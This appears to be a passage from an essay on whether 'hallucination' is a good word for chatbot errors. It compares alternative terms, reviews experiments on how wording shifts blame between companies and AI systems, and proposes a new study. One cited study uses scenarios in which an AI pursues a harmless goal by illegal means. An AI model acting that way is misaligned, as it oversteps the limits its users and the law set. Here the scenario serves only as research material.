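Gunkel and Coghlan would judge the answer without considering the machine's attitude. Wyatt develops this into a definition under which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. So a list of five nonexistent articles is bullshit, but a chatbot's report that finds real flaws in a philosopher's draft is not. The definition avoids anthropomorphism, but Wyatt deliberately leaves the cause of a bad answer for separate study.

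"Fabrication" has attracted less argument, and Osler and Wyatt both describe invented references as "fabricated" without defending the choice. The word can suggest intent, as in "fabricated evidence", so it is also somewhat anthropomorphic. It has the advantage of being narrow if people use it only for claims that a model produced without a source.

Pantsar and Fabry ask why we need a metaphor at all when we have "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" and "wrong". These words imply nothing about a machine's mind. But Pantsar and Fabry also want people to understand why chatbots make mistakes, and calling an answer "wrong" doesn't explain why the chatbot got it wrong.

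LaCroix and colleagues suggest a literal description, "output divergence from training distribution", which means roughly that the output departs from the patterns in the training text. This is a poor replacement, because a model can be wrong by following those patterns closely. They themselves describe an invented citation as a statistically likely sequence given the training distribution.

A company could also sort failures by intent. Auditors have traditionally called an unintended misstatement in a firm's accounts an "error" and a deliberate one an "irregularity". The same distinction would separate a model's wrong answer about someone's birthday from the edit that made Grok talk about South Africa. It would not separate a bad guess from a bad search, since both are unintended.

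### One stale answer, one bad source and one invented citation

Three real failures show which terms distinguish between causes. In 2025, chatbots named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death, an error that is assumed in the table to come from old training text. In 2024, Google's AI Overview recommended glue on pizza because of a joke on Reddit. In 2023, a lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

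| Term | Pope Francis (stale) | Glue on pizza (bad source) | Court decisions (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hallucination": a plausible falsehood | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Hallucination", older sense: text its source does not support | No source to compare | No | No source to compare |
| "Confabulation": filling a gap in memory | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| "Confabulation", as NIST defines it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
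| "Bullshit": indifference to truth | Yes, like all answers | Yes, like all answers | Yes, like all answers |
| "Bullshit", as Wyatt defines it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Wrong" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Divergence from training distribution" | No | Doubtful | No, by the paper's own account |
| "Error", in the auditors' sense | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Fabrication" | No | No | Yes |

Most of the substitutes are new catch-all labels. "Fabrication" and "confabulation" in its narrow sense identify the invented decisions, but neither distinguishes the other two failures from each other. Those have to be named by their causes, stale knowledge and a retrieval gap.

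Even these names overlap. If the chatbot could have searched for the pope and didn't, its answer involved a retrieval gap as well as stale knowledge. "Retrieval gap" is itself a small catch-all, covering both a search that never ran and one that found a joke. Choosing the right name also takes evidence. A lawyer can look up a court decision and find that it doesn't exist, but that won't show whether the chatbot made it up or copied it from a web page that cited it.

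### Reasons to keep the word

The best argument for "hallucination" is that people already know the word. LaCroix and colleagues observe that people can normally say "LLMs hallucinate" without explaining it, while anyone who denies it has to explain what they mean. They count this as part of the manipulation, but it also makes the word useful as a quick warning. The KMWorld columnist adds that a hallucination seems real to the person having it, which suits a falsehood that a chatbot states confidently. Osler keeps the word partly because it is already established, and doubts that there is "one true metaphor", since different metaphors highlight different features.

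A warning doesn't need the word "hallucination", however. The notice that helped OpenAI in the Georgia case referred to "inaccurate information", which needs no explanation. And a familiar word may only spread a misunderstanding if people don't know which answers to check.

Researchers can make "hallucination" more precise by defining subtypes, as Maynez and colleagues did with intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations. This is a good reason to keep the word in research papers, but it helps the public less, because company statements and news reports tend to omit the subtype.

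Replacing the word would also make it harder to compare incidents from 2024 and 2028, because someone would have to work out which old entries belonged under which new name. Keeping the word and adding the cause would be easier. Kaplan could have written that Meta AI's denials were hallucinations that occurred because the chatbot had not searched the web, if that was true. The word would still wrongly imply that the chatbot perceives things, but Meta's engineers would know what to fix.

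## What experiments show about wording and blame

Critics of the word "hallucination", including a writer for the United Nations University, argue that it shifts blame from the company to the machine. An experiment could test this by showing two groups the same company statement, changing only the name of the failure, and asking whom they blame. Nobody seems to have published one that compares "hallucination" with a term for a specific cause. The closest studies compare company responses to an AI failure, machine errors with human errors, or descriptions that make a machine sound more or less human.

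### Denials, excuses and apologies

The first evidence on AI crises predates ChatGPT and comes from Prahl and Goh (2021), who reviewed 23 AI failures, the companies' responses and the news coverage that followed. Several responses from existing crisis theories seemed to work for AI, while others tended to fail. Prahl and Goh also noticed a new strategy, in which a company exploits uncertainty about who is accountable for an AI system. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues describe this strategy, "mirroring", as blaming the public for misusing the technology, much as Musk did when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts".

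Case reviews can't show that a company's response caused the coverage it got, because a company may find it easier to apologise for a minor failure, which would get milder coverage anyway. An experiment can hold the failure constant and change only the response.

For an experiment, Sera Choi, a doctoral student at Colorado State University, invented a company whose AI recruiting tool favoured men. According to PR Daily's *The best way to respond to an AI crisis*, the company either denied the problem, apologised and promised changes, or made the excuse that the AI's bias did not reflect its own views. Denial worked worst. The effects of the apology and the excuse did not differ significantly, but this doesn't prove that they work equally well, especially as PR Daily gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference. Of the three responses, the excuse is the most like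 "hallucination" because it separates the company from what its AI produced, although it names no cause.

Jimenez Barreto and colleagues tested mirroring on 586 Americans, using an invented airline whose chatbot had failed. Participants read a news story that blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developers or the customers. They then read a reply in which the airline blamed its customers, with or without sympathy for them. When the reply showed no sympathy, the airline's reputation averaged 3.96 on a seven-point scale if the news story had also blamed customers, and 3.46 if it had blamed anyone else. When the reply was sympathetic, the averages were 4.28 and 4.29, so it made almost no difference whom the story had blamed.

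This result isn't evidence that companies should blame customers. The airline blamed them in every version, so the experiment couldn't test whether accepting responsibility would have worked better. It also measured the airline's reputation after the reply, not how much participants thought the airline was at fault.

### A machine's mistake or a person's?

Naming a technical cause seems to protect a company. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), by the marketing researchers Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi, reports eight experiments on brands that had caused harm. People reacted less negatively to a brand when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had. They saw an algorithm as less able to act on its own and therefore less responsible. The difference shrank when the algorithm had human traits.

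These results agree with Coombs's distinction between technical and human error. They also suggest that Amazon risked more damage to its general reputation by blaming an engineer than it would have by blaming Kiro. But the experiments compared two different causes, an algorithm's error and a person's error. They don't show whether it matters if a company calls the same error a "hallucination" or a "fabrication".

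People who blame an AI for its actions may still hold its developers responsible. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used scenarios in which a person gave an AI a harmless goal and the AI pursued it by illegal means. Participants blamed the AI more than the person, but in further experiments they still held the developers causally responsible. They judged developers who had ignored safety evaluations much like developers who had never run any. If the public reasons the same way, a company gains little by showing that it didn't know about a fault it could have looked for.

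A court can't make an AI system pay, so somebody else has to take on its share of the blame. To find out who, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases, one of which involved an AI system that lost a business's data. They divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

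In the first round, 36% put some fault on the AI in at least one case. Three participants gave identical answers about a leaked manuscript, then revised them in different ways:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One participant's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

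One participant transferred the AI's whole share to the company. Another kept the proportions among the other three parties roughly the same. The third moved the AI's whole share to the victim and the user, and also reduced the company's. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 73% shifted some of that blame to the victim or the user. Most of these shifted no more than was needed to keep the proportions the same, and only 27% of the 97 answers shifted more. No comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some people may also have changed their minds for other reasons.

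Nguyen and colleagues did not vary the wording, but their results suggest that if "hallucination" does lead people to blame the machine, part of that blame may end up with the person who trusted it. The study also casts some doubt on the idea that people blame machines because they think machines can plan or feel. Participants who believed this of the AI systems they used every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the scenarios.

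### Changing the grammar

Small changes in wording can affect how people judge an accident. In an experiment by the psychologists Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, some people read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and set fire to a tablecloth, while others read that "the candle toppled". Readers of the first version blamed her more and thought she should pay more. Another team has since replicated the result.

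Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, applied the idea to a chatbot called Dr. A.I. They told 122 students that it had recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which several people went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. was an agent that "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other it was an instrument, and the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students rated everyone's responsibility from 1 to 100, with these averages:

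| | AI as agent (57 students) | AI as instrument (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72 | 69 |
| The AI | 50 | 49 |
| The patients | 43 | 42 |

The averages barely differ. Petersen and Almor consider them uninformative because many answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100, so they used a statistical model that took the students' experience with AI into account. In this analysis, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the text described it as an agent. They also report that the agent version reduced the responsibility assigned to the company. But the company's average was slightly higher in that version, so the finding needs replication.

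The texts also differed in more than grammar, because "made an error" appears only in the agent version. The groups were so small that a simple comparison of averages would reliably detect a difference in the company's rating only if it were about 12 points or more. Experience with AI was much more strongly associated with the answers than grammar was. The AI's rating averaged 60 among the least experienced quarter of students and 34 among the most experienced quarter.

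A much larger experiment found almost no effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half the articles used human-like wording, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do" instead of "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and answered questions about jobs, safety testing and loss of control.

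The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 of 13 measures, including all three rankings of responsibility. For language models alone, the evidence still favoured no difference in how responsible developers were ranked, but it was inconclusive for users and for the AI.

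Another 97 people read alarming articles about AI catastrophes, as a check that reading could change opinions in one session. They became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their rankings of users and developers hardly changed. Those rankings may have been hard to shift, which makes the lack of an effect on blame less convincing than the lack of an effect on other opinions.

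The articles also explained the technology in general terms rather than addressing a failure. In one of the harms that participants judged, a restaurant's chatbot tells a customer the wrong opening times, which is very similar to the wrong polling hours. But the researchers varied the wording of the articles, not the company's explanation of the error.

Two other studies also found little effect. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) surveyed 954 people for *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* and found that human-like product descriptions did not increase their overall trust in the products. A thesis, *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, is closer to a real crisis because its participants read about wrong medical advice that cost someone money. Describing the AI in human rather than mechanical terms had no significant effect on blame,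 but whether the adviser was an AI or a person did.

### The company's blame depends on how researchers ask

Giving an AI a personality is a stronger treatment than changing a verb. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes experiments by Minjoo Joo based on real incidents, such as software that put racist tags on photographs. In some versions, she gave the AI a name, an age, a height and a hobby. People who thought the AI had a more human-like mind blamed it considerably more.

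Participants tended to give the company a smaller share of the blame when they had to divide it, but they blamed the company as much as before when they rated each party separately. The apparent benefit to the company is partly arithmetic, because a larger share for the AI leaves less for everyone else. A jury may have to divide fault this way, but a member of the public can be angry with both the chatbot and its maker.

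De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, advises managers, drawing on his own research at Harvard Business School. He reports that people judge humanised AI more harshly and tend to blame the AI first. People also blame a company more if it overstated what its AI could do, so its advertising before a failure may matter as well as its explanation afterwards. The Munich judges reasoned similarly when they held Google's praise of its Overviews against the company.

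De Freitas also finds that one AI failure makes people lose trust in other AI systems. A company whose product has failed might therefore want to call the problem "industry-wide", while its competitors would prefer a specific cause they can say doesn't apply to them.

### Which explanations people accept from a chatbot

One experiment included both a specific explanation and a vague one. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, and asked them to choose between pairs of apologies. The chatbot said only that it was sorry, added an explanation, or expressed sympathy for the trouble it had caused. It then corrected the mistake.

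In one conversation, the chatbot got the time of a reservation wrong and explained that it had not accounted for the time zone. Participants clearly preferred this explanation to the other apologies. In another conversation, it made up a research paper, then explained that it generates answers from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. This explanation also ranked first, but not by a statistically significant margin.

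One possible reason is that the time zone explains this particular mistake, while the account of training patterns, like the word "hallucination", would fit any false answer. But the mistakes also differed in seriousness, and participants were less willing to trust a chatbot again after a made-up paper than after a wrong time. A fair comparison would give a vague and a specific explanation for the same mistake.

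An explanation can also backfire. In about 12% of the cases where participants rejected one, they said that it made excuses or shifted the blame. This was a particular problem when the chatbot had suggested nursing or teaching to a woman and blamed biases in its training data, a mistake for which people preferred a sympathetic apology. The experiment measured which apology people liked, and the apology came from the chatbot. People might be less forgiving of a company that gave the same explanation.

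### Road crashes and the choice of remedy

Research on road crashes has gone further in linking wording to repairs. Tara Goddard and colleagues (2019) gave 999 people one of three versions of a news report about a driver who hit a pedestrian. One version focused on the pedestrian and another on the driver. The third also focused on the driver but presented the crash as part of a wider pattern.

Readers of the driver-focused report blamed the pedestrian less and the driver more than readers of the pedestrian-focused one. Readers of the third version, which added wider context, were more likely to blame other factors, such as road design, and to support building safer roads. So a report can change both whom readers blame and what they want done. But the third version's effect may have come from its extra information rather than its phrasing. "A search returned an old page" likewise gives readers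 information that "hallucination" leaves out.

A description can also change what people believe about a technology, whether or not it changes whom they blame. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers showed people short videos that presented chatbots as companions, machines or tools. The companion video led viewers to credit chatbots with more developed thought and emotion. The other two changed viewers' attitudes to chatbots but not their beliefs about chatbots' mental capacities. If "hallucination" has a similar effect, a voter might blame the company just as much and still not know which answers to check.

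### A direct test of "hallucination"

In their review of the field, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) still call for controlled and long-term research on how such language affects people. A direct test of "hallucination" could use the wrong polling hours. All participants would read that a chatbot told voters in an invented county that the polls closed at 6 p.m., when they closed at 8, and that some people stayed home as a result. They would then read the company's statement, in which only one sentence would vary between participants.

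| Version | The sentence that changes |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | "The answer was a hallucination." |
| Outdated data | "The county changed its hours after our model's training data ended." |
| Failed search | "Our chatbot searched the web and found an old page." |
| Company rule | "We had told our chatbot not to search the web for questions about elections." |
| Plain description | "Our model produced a time that came from no source." |
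| No cause | "The answer was wrong." |

The first four versions give the explanations a company might choose between. The last two help explain any difference in how people respond. If people blame the company less after "hallucination" than after the company rule, they may be reacting to the word or to the absence of a human decision. The plain description names the same cause as "hallucination" without the metaphor, so comparing those two isolates the effect of the word. The version with no cause shows whether the label has any effect beyond that of a simple admission.

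After reading the statement, participants would answer questions in this order:

1. What should the company change? They would answer in their own words, because a list of repairs would teach them about causes they hadn't thought of.
2. How much is each party to blame? They would rate the company, the chatbot, the election office and the voters separately, then divide 100 points among them. Joo's results show why both measures are necessary.
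3. Which answers would they check? They would see answers from the same chatbot about an old event, a recent one and tomorrow's opening hours, and say how far they trusted each.
4. Which repair would have prevented the error? They would now choose from a list that included newer training data, a better search, a different rule and training the model to abstain.

The first and last questions measure which repairs readers prefer, and the third measures trust. The third and last also test understanding. In the third, a reader who has understood the outdated-data explanation should trust the answer about the recent event less than the one about the old event. Blame has no such correct answer, because someone who blames the company less because the county changed its hours may be judging it fairly.

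To test whether a label can unfairly protect a company, the researchers could then tell all participants that an independent investigation had found the company's rule to be the cause. Participants who had first read "hallucination" should now blame the company at least as much as those who had read about the rule from the start. If they blamed it less, the label would still be affecting their judgment after the correction.

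If "hallucination" led to less blame than both the plain description and the company rule, and the plain description did not itself lower blame, the critics would be right about the word. If the plain description and "hallucination" led to the same blame, and both to less than the company rule, the critics would be wrong about the word, but a company could still reduce the blame it received by naming a technical cause when the real cause was a decision.

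### Small effects and short experiments

Any effect of a single word is likely to be small. If answers varied as much as they did for the company in Petersen and Almor's study, the test would need about 330 people per version, or about 2,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference on a 100-point scale. Correcting for three planned comparisons would raise the total to about 2,600. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

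A difference of five points usually matters little in one reader's opinion, but it could matter more in court. Nguyen and colleagues explain that under one common American rule, a victim who bears half the fault or more gets no compensation. Under that rule, a victim whose share of the fault rose from 48% to 52% would lose all compensation.

Invented companies make an experiment easier to control but less realistic. Participants have no earlier opinion of the company, whereas most people already have one of Google or Musk. Participants also read the whole statement, while much of the public sees only a headline. Researchers could show some participants just the headline "Company blames AI hallucination" and see whether they blame the company differently from those who read the whole statement.

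Reactions measured a minute after reading may also fade, so the researchers could ask the same questions again two weeks later. A separate group could then read about a second failure with the same explanation, to test Coombs's prediction that an excuse works less well after a similar crisis.

A single session cannot reproduce years of hearing the word "hallucination", and Hou and colleagues note that gradual exposure might have effects their experiment could not detect. Many participants will already know the word from news reports and from chatbots they use. Familiarity might make it seem like an ordinary technical term or a tired excuse. Asking participants beforehand what they think it means would help distinguish these possibilities.
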